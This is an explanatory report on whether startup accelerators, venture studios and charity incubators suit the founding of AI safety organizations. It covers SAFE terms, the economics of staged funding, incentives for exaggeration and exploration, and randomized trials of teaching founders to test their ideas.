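# Startup and biotech venture creation as models for founding AI safety organizations

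## What accelerators, venture studios and charity incubators do

An AI safety organization is a nonprofit or company whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from advanced artificial intelligence through research, testing, tools or policy work. People who want to found one are often advised to copy institutions that create organizations in other fields. Startup accelerators spend a few months giving young companies money, advice and introductions to investors. Venture studios, most prominent in biotechnology, come up with ideas for companies and build them themselves. Charity incubators research ideas for nonprofits and recruit people to carry them out. All of these institutions assume that someone can tell within a few years whether a new organization is succeeding, which is doubtful for much AI safety work.

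### What an AI safety organization produces

Some of these organizations sell products or services. *AI safety needs startups*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, lists several with plausible buyers: services that help startups catch misuse of their platforms, monitoring software and run-time guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs), audits and certificates for models, and insurance with terms tied to safety. Companies that automate critical work with AI have their own reasons to want early warning of errors. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares this market to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that made online business possible by building customers' trust in the systems. The comparison may hold for security tools and testing. Beyond those, large markets for important safety work are hard to find, as Thibodeau (2025) reports in *What Makes an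 AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, based on his own search for a company to start.

Other organizations give their work away. A research group publishes papers on questions such as whether a model would deceive its operators, and a policy institute briefs governments. Donors fund this work, but they usually don't use it themselves. *Don't default to nonprofit*, published by Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, describes the typical nonprofit cycle as raising money from donors, spending it, and going back to the donors. A typical startup raises money from investors, spends it until customers bring in revenue, and then lives on that revenue. Whether an organization sells its work or gives it away does not depend entirely on its legal form. A nonprofit may charge for its services, and a test of a dangerous capability can go to an AI company under contract or onto a public website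 for free. But a nonprofit cannot legally sell shares, and much of the process of founding a startup is designed for selling them.

### How an accelerator works: Y Combinator

An accelerator is a fixed-length program that takes a batch of existing teams and gives them money, advice and introductions to investors. Y Combinator, in California, is the best known. According to its *Press* page, it has funded over 5,000 companies since 2005. More than a dozen of them now trade publicly, and more than 100 are valued above $1 billion.

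Anyone can apply to Y Combinator online. It interviews the promising teams and typically decides the same day. Y Combinator's *YC Interview Guide* describes the interview as a ten-minute video call with two or three partners and no slides. The partners ask what the company does, where its users come from, how fast it is growing and whether users stay, and they may ask for a demonstration. Many applicants can answer few of these questions. According to Y Combinator's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on average 40% of the funded companies in a batch are just an idea, and most have no revenue, so the partners must in large part be judging the people.

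Every accepted company gets the same $500,000, through a contract called a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. Carolynn Levy created it at Y Combinator in 2013. An investor hands over money now and receives a right to shares later, when the company first sells shares at an agreed price (a "priced round"). This lets both sides put off the question of what a company with no revenue is worth. Usually they negotiate only one number, the valuation cap, which is the highest company value at which the investor's money will convert into shares. In the current form of the contract, the investor's stake just before the priced round brings in new money is, when the cap applies:

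stake = investment ÷ valuation cap

Y Combinator's *The SAFE* gives the example of founders who want to raise $1 million and are willing to sell 15% of the company. Their valuation cap is $1 million ÷ 0.15, or about $6.7 million.

Y Combinator invests in each startup in two parts, as Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal*. It puts in $125,000 for a fixed 7%, which implies a company value of about $1.8 million. The other $375,000 has no valuation cap of its own. It carries a "most favored nation" clause, which gives Y Combinator the best terms that any other SAFE investor gets between the start of the batch and the priced round. If the founders next raise money at a cap of $15 million, the $375,000 converts into 2.5%, and Y Combinator holds 9.5%. The priced round then dilutes all existing holders, so if its investors buy a fifth of the company, Y Combinator's stake falls to 7.6%, leaving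 aside any new shares for employees. Y Combinator also has the right to buy into later rounds to keep up its stake.

Y Combinator's program lasts three months and runs four times a year. *What Happens at YC* says the aim for most companies is to have a better product with more users, and more options for raising money. Partners lead groups of companies, divided into sections of six to ten, and hold office hours where founders can discuss that week's problems. Former participants give talks and buy from the new companies, which often find their first 40 to 50 paying customers in the Y Combinator community. These customers provide both revenue and informed criticism. A group that publishes research on AI deception could find readers in such a network but would be unlikely to find customers.

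The batch ends with Demo Day, when the founders present to an invited audience of about 1,000 investors and journalists, according to Y Combinator's *Demo Day FAQ*. Because so many investors see the same companies, they compete to invest, which tends to raise valuations. Partners keep advising founders through the negotiations that follow.

It is hard to tell from Y Combinator's record how much the program itself contributes. Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for people who build software products, estimates that about 4.5% of Y Combinator companies reach a $1 billion valuation, compared with 2.5% of other venture-funded startups at the same early stage. It also estimates that the program accepts about 1% of applicants, so the program may look successful because it chose people who would have succeeded anyway (a selection effect). Investors can tolerate more than 95 in 100 companies never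 reaching that valuation because the returns from the few that do make up for the rest. A donor who funds a hundred AI safety groups gets no such return from the one that succeeds, and may never learn which one it was.

Y Combinator (YC) sometimes accepts nonprofits. ABC Money's *YC Winter 2026 Demo Day Reveals 190 Startups Chasing AI* (2026) lists the ARC Prize Foundation in a batch of nearly 190 and describes its nonprofit status as unusual for the program. The foundation builds tests of progress toward AI with general, human-like abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already used these tests, so the foundation had users when it joined, though not paying customers. The standard investment does not suit a nonprofit, which has no shares for a SAFE to convert into.

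### Venture creation and charity incubation

In venture creation, a firm called a venture studio generates an idea itself, tests it, and then builds and funds a company around it. Its staff do the early work that an accelerator leaves to founders. In Flagship Pioneering's *Can innovations be made systematically*, Noubar Afeyan, who heads the biotech studio, says that raising investment funds is only how his firm finds capital, and that its own managers run the creation of companies as another business would run the making of medicines or cars. This approach also gives the studio control of the result. The World Economic Forum's *Flagship Pioneering* profile reports that the firm holds all patent rights on its innovations, whereas Y Combinator takes a minority stake in what somebody else invented.

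A charity incubator also begins with the idea, but it does not keep the organization. Charity Entrepreneurship is the best-known example. An incubator researches ideas for nonprofits, recruits founders who often have no idea of their own, pairs them, and gives each pair a first grant. The new charity then has to raise money from other donors. No one owns a stake in the charity, so no one profits if it grows, and the incubator has to estimate for itself how much good the charity does.

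| | Accelerator | Venture studio | Charity incubator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the idea | The founders, who often change it later | The firm's own staff | The program's researchers |
| Who supplies the team | The founders, who apply together or alone | The firm, from its staff and by hiring | The program, which recruits and pairs founders |
| Who pays | The accelerator, for a small stake; then outside investors and customers | The firm, from funds it raises; then outside investors | Donors, through a first grant and later gifts |
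| What counts as success | Users, revenue, further investment and finally a high valuation | Science that works and a company that gains value | Good done for the money, as the program and donors estimate it |
| What happens to failures | Founders change the plan or close the company; the accelerator loses its stake | The firm drops the project, ideally before spending much on it | Founders close the charity, or donors stop giving |

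### Cheap tests and money in parts

Advice to founders in all these settings relies on terms from two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. Steve Blank taught in the 2000s that new companies fail more often for lack of customers than for lack of a working product, so founders should test their guesses about customers before they build much. Eric Ries, who had taken Blank's course, combined this approach with ideas from lean manufacturing in *The Lean Startup* (2011).

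Ries calls the goal validated learning, which means testing the assumptions behind a venture with cheap experiments before spending more on it. The usual tool is a minimum viable product, the cheapest version of a product that can test an assumption about its users. The term is older than the book, but Ries and Blank popularized it. A founder who believes that hospitals will pay for scheduling software might first do the scheduling by hand for one hospital and send a bill. If the hospital refuses to pay but asks for help with staff records, the founder may pivot, meaning change the plan because a test contradicted an assumption. Y Combinator does not try to keep competing companies out of its batches, because startup ideas change so much that it would end up with competitors anyway.

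The hospital's refusal is informative because agreeing would mean spending money. A safety group can copy the procedure, for instance by running a new test of model behavior by hand on one model before writing software to run thousands of tests. It will learn whether the test works and perhaps whether an AI company wants it. The group would still be assuming that the test makes a disaster less likely, which no small experiment on users can check.

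Staged funding comes from venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. Investors release money in parts, called the seed round, Series A, Series B and so on, and review the results of each part before releasing the next. A milestone is a result, agreed in advance, on which the next release depends. A stop rule is a condition, also agreed in advance, that ends the project. Y Combinator's first investment is an exception. Nathoo writes that it depends on no milestones, and the accelerator commits the whole sum on the day it accepts a company. The reviews begin afterwards, when the founders have to convince outside investors. Anyone who copies this kind of first investment for safety research still has to decide who will do the later reviews and what they will assess.

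### The case for borrowing, and the main doubt

Ryan Kidd advocates for more AI safety founders and more programs to support them. The BlueDot Stories podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* introduces him as a quantum physicist who left academia and became co-executive director of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which trains AI safety researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) argues that the field gives too much standing to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to founders and people who build training programs.

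Kidd notes that applications to MATS grow 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows, while deployed research talent grows only 1.25-fold. He wants the field to be ten to a hundred times larger in eight years, which would take yearly growth of between 1.33-fold and 1.78-fold. At 1.25-fold, it would grow sixfold. He concludes that training programs and founders are the primary constraint, because a good founder recruits and employs many others. But applications can also outrun placements because more weak candidates apply, or because funders have no money for more salaries. The figures also don't measure how useful people's work is.

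Kidd writes that the people most worried about catastrophe from AI tend to be skeptical, cautious and fond of theory, which makes them poorly suited to winning over investors or shipping a rough first product. He also argues that research jobs in the field offer more status, better pay and better access to advisers than founding an organization does, and that grantmakers have at times deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations, while the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organizations, and he directs would-be founders to incubators and accelerators that understand the field, such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab.

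Kidd answers some objections. One is that the field lacks good ideas to build organizations around. He replies that many research agendas could absorb more people, and that if ideas really were scarce, the remedy would be to launch more bounties, contests and incubators in the hope of a few successes. Another is that fast growth would dilute the field's quality. He replies that grantmakers and advanced programs can maintain their standards, and that more research of a lower average quality could still do more good in total. A third is that great founders need no help. In response, he points to the startups that Y Combinator has produced, and to a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 without which he would have struggled to make the contacts that let MATS grow. The workshop is fair anecdotal evidence, but Y Combinator's successes are weaker evidence because they may owe more to how it selects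 founders than to the help it gives them.

Kidd opens the essay by declaring a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and field-builder and would gain from the change in status he recommends. He also calls the essay a set of "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like, and credits ChatGPT as a coauthor.

In the longest critical comment on Kidd's essay, a commenter agrees that more people should found organizations but disputes the comparison with startups. A startup founder who misunderstands the problem finds out when nobody buys the product. Safety organizations, the commenter writes, "don't have the forces of the market on our side", so their founders need a well-developed understanding of AI risk to recognize when they are going wrong. The commenter argues that encouraging young people who lack this understanding will, by default, produce companies that build vaguely safety-related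 practice environments for training AI models and sell them to the large AI developers. Kidd answered that he knew of two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The commenter still predicted that many more would appear within a year or two, because the business had become very profitable only recently.

A company with paying customers can still find it hard to tell whether its work improves AI safety. In an exchange attached to *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, one participant objects that sales show only whether a product helps customers with their immediate problems, so a company could keep improving its product without improving safety. The other side replies that even an excellent test for dangerous autonomy accomplishes nothing if no AI company adopts it, so selling the test and improving safety go together.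 It adds that most new nonprofits probably make no progress on the problem they set out to solve. This reply works for testing tools, which must be adopted to be useful, but not for a group whose product is a theory of how future systems might fail.

A donor-funded group hears mostly from donors and colleagues. *Don't default to nonprofit* lists contact with reality as something companies have and donor-funded organizations often lack. Academic peer review might supply some of that contact, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without ever leaving the field.

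Informed people disagree sharply about whether MATS participants have improved. In the discussion below his essay, Kidd says that the program has raised its bar with every round. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test have all gone up. The commenter thinks that the typical participant has become steadily worse and that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputes this. The falling acceptance rate is weak evidence of higher standards, because it also falls when more unsuitable people apply. On the ratings, the two largely agree that more of the mentors now want skill at running machine-learning experiments and that participants have more of it, but only Kidd counts this as progress.

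## When funding in stages works, in theory

Well-informed people can disagree about whether a training program for AI safety researchers is getting better or worse, so donors to new organizations should expect to back some bad ones. Staged funding lowers the cost of each mistake, because a donor can stop after seeing what the first payment produced. Economists treat that payment as the price of an option, which gives the donor the right to continue funding without an obligation to do so.

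### What the option is worth

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) illustrates the value of funding in stages with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its average return is $100, so funding it outright loses money. Suppose a test can first show whether the project has a 10% chance of success or none, and that one test in ten gives the good result. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average and still costs $110, for a gain of $890. After a bad result, the investor keeps the $110. The investor should therefore be willing to pay up to $89 for the test, a tenth of the $890 gain. The test is valuable, even though it doesn't improve the project, because nine times in ten it saves the investor from spending the $110.

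Investors need such tests because they are poor at predicting which companies will succeed. Kerr and his coauthors used the internal records of a large and successful venture capital firm to compare the scores its partners gave each company at the first investment with the money the company eventually returned. The correlation was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure covers only companies the firm funded, so the partners may have been better at turning away hopeless applicants than it suggests. Of all American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total returns.

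Real tests make mistakes in both directions. They fail some good projects and pass some bad ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, give a general formula for the value of a test, which looks like this if projects are either good or worthless:

V = p·s·X − [p·s + (1 − p)·f]·C2 − C1

V is the average gain from funding the project in two stages, which cost C1 and C2. The project is good with probability p, and a good project is worth X. A good project passes the test with probability s, and a bad one with probability f. The funder always pays C1, then pays C2 if the project passes the test and stops if it fails. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the project passes, whether it is good or bad.

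Suppose a research project costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of being good, and the funder would value a good result at $40 million. The first $0.5 million pays for work that tests whether the project is good, and the other $4.5 million pays for the rest of the work.

| Plan | s | f | Chance of paying for stage two | Chance that a project in stage two is good | V ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
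| Fund everything at once | none | none | 100% | 10% | −1.0 |
| Sharp test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 27% | 33% | +1.9 |
| Weak test | 0.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 12% | −0.4 |
| Sharp test that bad projects learn to pass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 63% | 14% | +0.3 |

Paying $4.5 million for a chance at $40 million makes sense only if that chance is above about 11%. Passing the sharp test raises it from 10% to 33%. Passing the weak test raises it to just under 12%, so the project is barely worth continuing, and the funder has already spent half a million dollars on the test. The main risk is a high f, the share of bad projects that pass, because nine projects in ten are bad. Each rise of ten percentage points in f costs the funder about $0.4 million, and once f reaches about 0.67 the sharp test has lost all its value.

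The price of the test can also affect what investors are willing to attempt. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's main example, a project costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, and the test is worth up to $8.9 million. If the test cost $5.5 million, an investor could afford a second stage of $45 million instead of $11 million. Kerr and his coauthors mention TerraPower, a nuclear energy company that can simulate its reactor on supercomputers. Before such simulations were possible, it would have had to build a power plant costing several billion dollars to find out whether the design worked. In internet software, where companies can rent computing power and use free code, industry observers put the cost of a first attempt at under $50,000, down from $5 million a decade earlier.

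Investors tend to move toward fields where tests are cheap and informative, even if other fields matter more to society. Venture capitalists put large sums into solar and biofuel companies, learned that these technologies need proof at full scale, and mostly moved to energy software. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that universities or governments are better placed to fund projects with large benefits to society when testing them costs too much for private investors. AI safety funders could follow the same pattern. A tool that flags dangerous outputs can show results within months, so a funder who insists on early proof will tend to fund such tools, even if theoretical work would have done more good.

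### Who decides what success is worth

For a company, X is eventually the price that another firm pays for it or the public pays for its shares, so an investor who guessed $40 million finds out whether the guess was right. For most safety research, X is a funder's judgment of how much a good result would reduce harm and how much that reduction is worth, and there is no buyer whose offer could correct that judgment.

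A funder's estimate of X can settle the decision before any test takes place. With the sharp test, the project is worth starting if X is above about $19 million. A funder who puts X at $15 million should refuse it, and one who puts X at $60 million should accept, though they agree about the people, the plan and the test. Above about $330 million, the funder does better by paying for everything at the start, because stopping a good project by mistake would lose more value than continuing all the bad ones would waste. Someone who thinks the research might prevent a catastrophe could easily arrive at a figure that high. For that person, no test result would be a reason to stop, so dividing the money into stages would make no difference.

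A safety funder will also struggle to find out how good its tests are. Kerr and his coauthors could compare partners' scores with results because every investment had a measurable financial return. A donor can count how many grantees passed a review, but estimating s and f also requires knowing which grantees were doing good work. If reviewers and grantees share the same mistaken idea of good work, both will think the test is accurate.

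Failure rates don't settle the matter either. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe their earlier study of startups that first raised venture capital between 1984 and 2004. Those funded during investment booms failed more often, but among the companies that went public, those from the booms had higher valuations and more patents, which other inventors cited more often. They infer that investors had taken bigger risks during booms, not that they had become careless. A safety funder whose grantees mostly fail may also be taking bigger risks, or may just be choosing badly. To tell which, it would need to know how large the successes were, and that again depends on its estimate of X.

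### How projects learn to pass

Reviewing a project before each round of funding is what makes staging valuable, but a founder who knows that a bad review will end the funding has a reason to make the results look better than they are. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, call this window dressing. In their model, the investor keeps the option to abandon a project, and the founder responds by biasing its short-term performance upward.

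Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. They had described it in an earlier version of the paper, *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*. They found that under an ordinary mixture of debt and shares, the founder will always manipulate the results. Under convertible debt, flattering results still make the investor less likely to close the company, but they also make the investor more likely to exchange the loan for shares. That exchange leaves the founder with a smaller part of the profits, so the founder has less to gain by exaggerating.

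A grant has no such built-in penalty. A nonprofit that makes a weak result look strong gets the second payment and risks only its reputation, if somebody later checks. For example, a group developing a method to detect deception in AI models might report the method's accuracy on the same examples it used to build it. In the worked example, this could raise f from 0.2 to 0.6, which would reduce the project's value to the funder from $1.9 million to $0.3 million. The test would still pass nine in ten good projects, so a funder who looks only at the best grantees would not notice the problem.

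Kerr and colleagues write that venture capitalists often bring in new investors at each round, so that someone who did not choose the company has to evaluate it. They compare this to academic tenure, where a university asks outside scholars to review a researcher after a fixed number of years. Donors could copy this practice, though it is only a partial defense. New reviewers have less reason to defend the original decision, but they are not necessarily better at spotting exaggerated results, especially in a small field where they may know the applicants or share their assumptions.

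A milestone can also do damage without any dishonesty. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) summarizes a 1991 model of this by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer measures performance on each. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker shifts effort to it from the others. Paying for performance may therefore be a mistake even if the measure is accurate.

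In a safety organization, the tasks that are hard to count may be the ones that matter most. If a funder ties the next payment to the number of tests of model behavior that a group publishes, the staff will write more tests and have less time to help AI companies use them or to work out whether a model that passes is safe. Every published test may be sound, so an auditor checking the milestone would find nothing wrong. But if this shift in effort makes a good project worth $30 million instead of $40 million, the value of funding it with the sharp test falls from $1.9 million to about $1 million. More careful reviewing would help against window dressing but would not prevent this loss. The funder would have to give the milestone less weight, or consider parts of the work that it can only judge subjectively.

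Manso also cites an older argument by Holmström that performance measures are noisier for innovative work, so pay for such work should depend less on them. This is a problem for funders of new research, because the uncertainty that makes the option to stop valuable also makes the evidence for stopping less reliable.

### Why exploration needs tolerance of early failure

In Manso's model, a worker does a job over two periods, and nobody yet knows the best way to do it. In each period, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method looks worse at first, but a success with it would show that it is better than the conventional one. The employer sees successes and failures but not which method the worker used.

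Suppose a conventional method succeeds half the time. A new one has an expected success rate of 40%, which would rise to 80% after one success. A worker who uses the conventional method for two periods can expect 1.0 successes. A worker who tries the new method first, then keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the conventional one, can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02. Trying the new method is slightly better over two periods, and would be better still over more, because the worker could use the discovery for longer. But it raises the chance of failure in the first period from 50% to 60%.

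A reward for success in the first period encourages caution. In Manso's model, the cheapest contract that gets the worker to explore pays nothing for a first-period success by itself. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may also pay for early failure, because failing is then better evidence that the worker tried something new.

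The result most relevant to staged grants is about commitment. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can get a worker to repeat a conventional method as cheaply as one long contract can, but that no series of short contracts does as well as the best long one at getting the worker to explore. If the new method takes much more effort than the conventional one, short contracts cannot produce exploration at all, because rewarding first-period success leads the worker to use the conventional method and rewarding failure leads the worker to shirk. A safety group that has to renew its grant every year based on that year's results is working under a series of short contracts, so its staff may sensibly choose questions that are sure to yield a paper.

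In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal pushes people toward safe methods but also discourages shirking, and either effect can be larger. A worker who explores a new method abandons it if it fails, and the employer tolerates the worker's failure. Tolerating failure therefore conflicts much less with stopping projects early than it appears to. A large laboratory can close a project and give its researchers another one. A new organization founded around a single idea usually can't, so stopping the idea means closing the organization and putting its founders out of work. A funder could soften this by promising the founders a salary while they look for their next project, or by letting them use the remaining money to test a different idea.

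Tolerance for failure can affect which projects funders accept, as well as what researchers attempt, which is Manso's concern. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors usually set one policy for all their projects, because they want a reputation for being friendly to founders or because their organization finds it hard to close projects. An investor who has promised not to stop projects early will choose safer ones, because the option to stop is worth the most on risky projects. A donor who never cuts anyone off may have grantees who feel free to explore, but may also have selected people whose plans were not very adventurous. Promising to support the founders without promising to continue the project avoids at least part of this problem.

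Some laboratory evidence supports Manso's theory. Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, gave people a task that required choosing between exploring and repeating what already worked. People innovated more and performed better when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they received a fixed wage or ordinary pay for performance. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reported that 60% of the fixed-wage group finished with the best location, compared with 40% of those on ordinary pay for performance. A fixed wage resembles a grant without conditions, so this evidence suggests that such a grant is better for exploration than payment by immediate results, but worse than a reward for eventual success. However, the experimenters knew which location was best and could pay people for finding it. A funder of safety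 research would have to decide what counts as eventual success before promising to reward it.

### Good projects without a next funder

Staging can also end a project that passes its test, because the founders have to raise more money and it may no longer be available, for reasons unrelated to their work. Investors call this financing risk. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models a company that needs a fixed sum in each period until it fails or is bought. Before investing, each investor considers whether others will fund the company in the next period.

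In this model, the strongest companies can always raise money and the weakest never can. Those in between get funding only if investors expect others to fund them later. All the investors are rational, and there is enough capital for every worthwhile project, but expecting a shortage is enough to cause one, provided that the expectation makes the company less valuable today. In the main version of the model, it does so because a buyer offers less for a company that has no other source of funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf add that nervous employees looking for other jobs would have a similar effect. Nobody is going to buy a research nonprofit, so losing staff is the more likely danger there. If its grant ends in four months, its best researchers may leave before the donor has read its report.

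A richer investor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If it makes sense for other investors to stay away when the next payment comes due, it makes sense for the richer one too. Without a binding promise, only an investor who can fund the company indefinitely would solve it. At a 10% rate of return, a company that needs $5 million per period would need an investor willing to dedicate $50 million to it. For a nonprofit, this would amount to an endowment.

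A promise to keep paying protects the company, but it weakens the investor's option to stop. Ideally, the contract would continue the funding if other investors pulled back and end it if the project was failing. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that venture capitalists sometimes write such contracts by tying payments to milestones. These contracts rarely cover more than one later round, and clear milestones are very hard to specify for innovative projects. Without one, the founders may go on spending committed money after the evidence has turned against the project. An investor can therefore safely promise all the money for a coal power plant, because its technology needs no further experiments. A company developing a new kind of biofuel refinery has to build pilot plants first and raise more money after each one.

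In the worked example, suppose a research project that passes the sharp test has only an even chance of getting money for its second stage. The value of starting it falls from $1.9 million to $0.7 million, which is still better than committing all $5 million at the start and losing $1 million on average. Now suppose the project uses an established method and has a 50% chance of being good instead of 10%. Committing everything is then worth $15 million, while staging with an even chance of a second funder is worth only about $7.3 million. The established project should therefore get all its money in advance, while the experimental one should be funded in stages, even though it will sometimes end for lack of money after a successful first stage.

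Kerr and colleagues observe that a biotech startup can also sell a partly tested drug to a pharmaceutical firm, because the buyer can verify the science and a patent protects it. A safety group with a promising early result usually has no equivalent buyer. It may depend on a few donors, and if one of them changes its priorities, good results may not be enough to keep that donor's funding.

The first donor can help by promising the second payment on condition that the project passes. In the example, only 27% of projects pass the sharp test, so a donor that started ten should expect to make about $12 million in second payments, rather than the $45 million it would owe if all ten passed. It would need a larger reserve in case more passed than expected. It would also need a milestone clear enough that both sides could agree on whether the project had met it, which is easier for software than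 for a research agenda.

### How long a stage should last

Shorter funding stages give the funder more chances to stop, but they also interrupt the researchers more often. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied how investors handle this tradeoff in a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. He theorized that investors should watch a company more closely when its founders have more room to act against the investors' interests. This is more likely when the company owns few physical assets and most of its value lies in its potential growth.

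The data fit the theory. Investors monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, higher spending on research and development, and higher market values relative to book value. They also concentrated on young and high-technology companies, where founders know much more about the business than outsiders do. Gompers notes that at each review they kept the option to stop funding projects with little chance of going public.

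A safety research group owns almost nothing except computers and spends nearly all its money on research. By the standards of Gompers's investors, it should get short funding stages and frequent reviews. Manso's results suggest nearly the opposite for exploratory work. Gompers shows how investors behaved, but not that reviewing companies more often made them do better. His investors were also looking for signs that a company might go public, which is a visible outcome, and frequent reviews are less useful if the reviewers don't know what to look for.

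Some evidence from business supports the objection that staging makes people short-sighted. Manso cites a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) in which most financial executives said they would pass up a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. He also cites evidence from Seru (2010) that managers in conglomerates avoid novel projects because headquarters might move their resources elsewhere. Executives who fear the stock market are in a somewhat different position from scientists who fear a grant committee, but Manso also mentions evidence from long research grants that supports the same objection.

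Defenders of staging can reply that the problem is short stages and poor tests. Researchers have less reason to chase quick results if the review comes after a good project has had time to show something. Suppose the funder spends $2 million before the review instead of $0.5 million, leaving $3 million for the second stage. Under the formula, if the extra time turns the weak test into the sharp one, the project's value rises from −$0.4 million to +$0.8 million. In that case, the funder could spend up to $3 million of the $5 million before the review and still come out slightly ahead. But if the test is still weak after the longer wait, the value drops to −$1.1 million, slightly worse than funding everything at once.

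So the reply is right when waiting produces better evidence. A group building software to monitor AI systems may need eighteen months to get it into use at a company, and by then its failures will be hard to hide. A review after three months would mostly measure how well the group writes progress reports. But a longer wait can also make a test worse, because people with a bad project have more time to learn what the reviewers like.

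In Manso's model, timely feedback on performance is essential for exploration, because the worker has to know whether the new method is working before choosing what to do next. A funder could talk to a group every month and offer criticism, but promise not to reconsider the grant for two years. This would keep most of the benefit of monitoring without putting the researchers' funding at risk in each conversation. However, the funder would keep paying for some months in which it already suspects that the project is bad.

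For some research, neither waiting nor talking will make the test much more informative. For example, researchers may not be able to check a theory about how future AI systems might deceive their operators until those systems exist. With the original weak test, splitting the $5 million is the best choice only if the funder values success at between about $47 million and $55 million. Below that range the funder should refuse the project, and above it the funder should pay for all of it at the start. The decision then depends almost entirely on what the funder thinks of the people and the idea before the work begins. The venture capital partners' scores at that stage had very little to do with how their companies turned out.

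## Randomized trials of startup experimentation methods

Founders can test an idea themselves before any funder has to judge it. Since 2016, management researchers, several of them at Bocconi University in Milan, have run randomized trials of courses that teach founders how to test their ideas. The researchers randomly assign founders to different versions of the course, so selection effects should not explain the differences between the groups. The clearest result is that founders who learn to test their ideas carefully drop more of them than founders in the comparison groups do.

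### What the founders learned

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2019) reports the first trial, run in Milan in 2016 with 116 Italian startups that had done little to test their ideas. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) adds trials in Milan, Turin and London, and analyzes all 759 firms together.

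In each trial, both groups attended the same number of sessions on the same topics. They learned to fill in a business model canvas, a chart of nine parts of a business such as its customers, revenue and costs. They also learned to gather evidence through interviews, surveys and A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users at random and compare the responses. The same instructors taught both groups, at separate times, and gave both feedback. The control group could use these tools however it liked. The treatment group also had to write down a theory of why their business would be valuable to customers, derive hypotheses from it that could prove false, and test them. In the second Milan trial, this included choosing a measure and a clear threshold for whether a hypothesis passed, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials.

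The researchers who ran the first trial describe Inkdome, a startup that planned a search engine for tattoo artists, in an article for the economics website VoxEU. Its founders had four hypotheses: people with tattoos go to different artists, they look for artists online, the search takes time, and they find all the information they need online. The founders interviewed 50 potential customers and would launch the search engine only if all four hypotheses passed a 60% threshold. The first three passed and the fourth failed, so they dropped the search engine. The interviews had also shown that customers lacked information about which artists were reliable, so the founders tested an online service that would advise people on finding the right artist, and decided to invest in that instead.

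A threshold makes it harder for founders to explain away a bad result, but it doesn't make the test accurate. With 50 interviews, a claim that is true of 55% of customers will pass a 60% threshold more than a quarter of the time.

### Closures, pivots and revenue

Across the four trials, 34% of firms closed their projects during follow-up. The scientific training raised the closure rate by 9.8 percentage points, from roughly 29% to 39%, and treated founders closed their projects about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. The table shows how the treated group differed from the control group in each trial. The p-value after each figure is the chance of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

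| Trial | Firms | Closures (percentage points) | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue per firm (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (p = 0.65) | +0.26 (p = 0.02) | +10,799 (p = 0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (p = 0.04) | +0.01 (p = 0.86) | +1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (p = 0.08) | −0.47 (p = 0.19) | +3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (p = 0.04) | −0.04 (p = 0.59) | +12,228 (p = 0.16) |
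| All four | 759 | +9.8 (p = 0.001) | −0.05 (p = 0.49) | +6,999 (p = 0.03) |

A radical pivot is a major change in what a firm offers or which customers it serves. In the first trial, treated firms made 26 pivots and control firms made 12, according to VoxEU, but none of the later trials found a clear increase. In the combined data, treated founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that a founder with a theory tries the most promising alternatives first, and so expects little from a third or fourth attempt. They developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

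Treated firms earned about €7,000 more on average, but this figure depends heavily on a few firms. In the first trial, only nine treated firms and eight control firms earned anything. One firm in the combined sample earned €1.49 million, which alone would raise its group's average by about €3,900. The difference was positive in all four trials, but it was clearly distinguishable from zero only in Turin.

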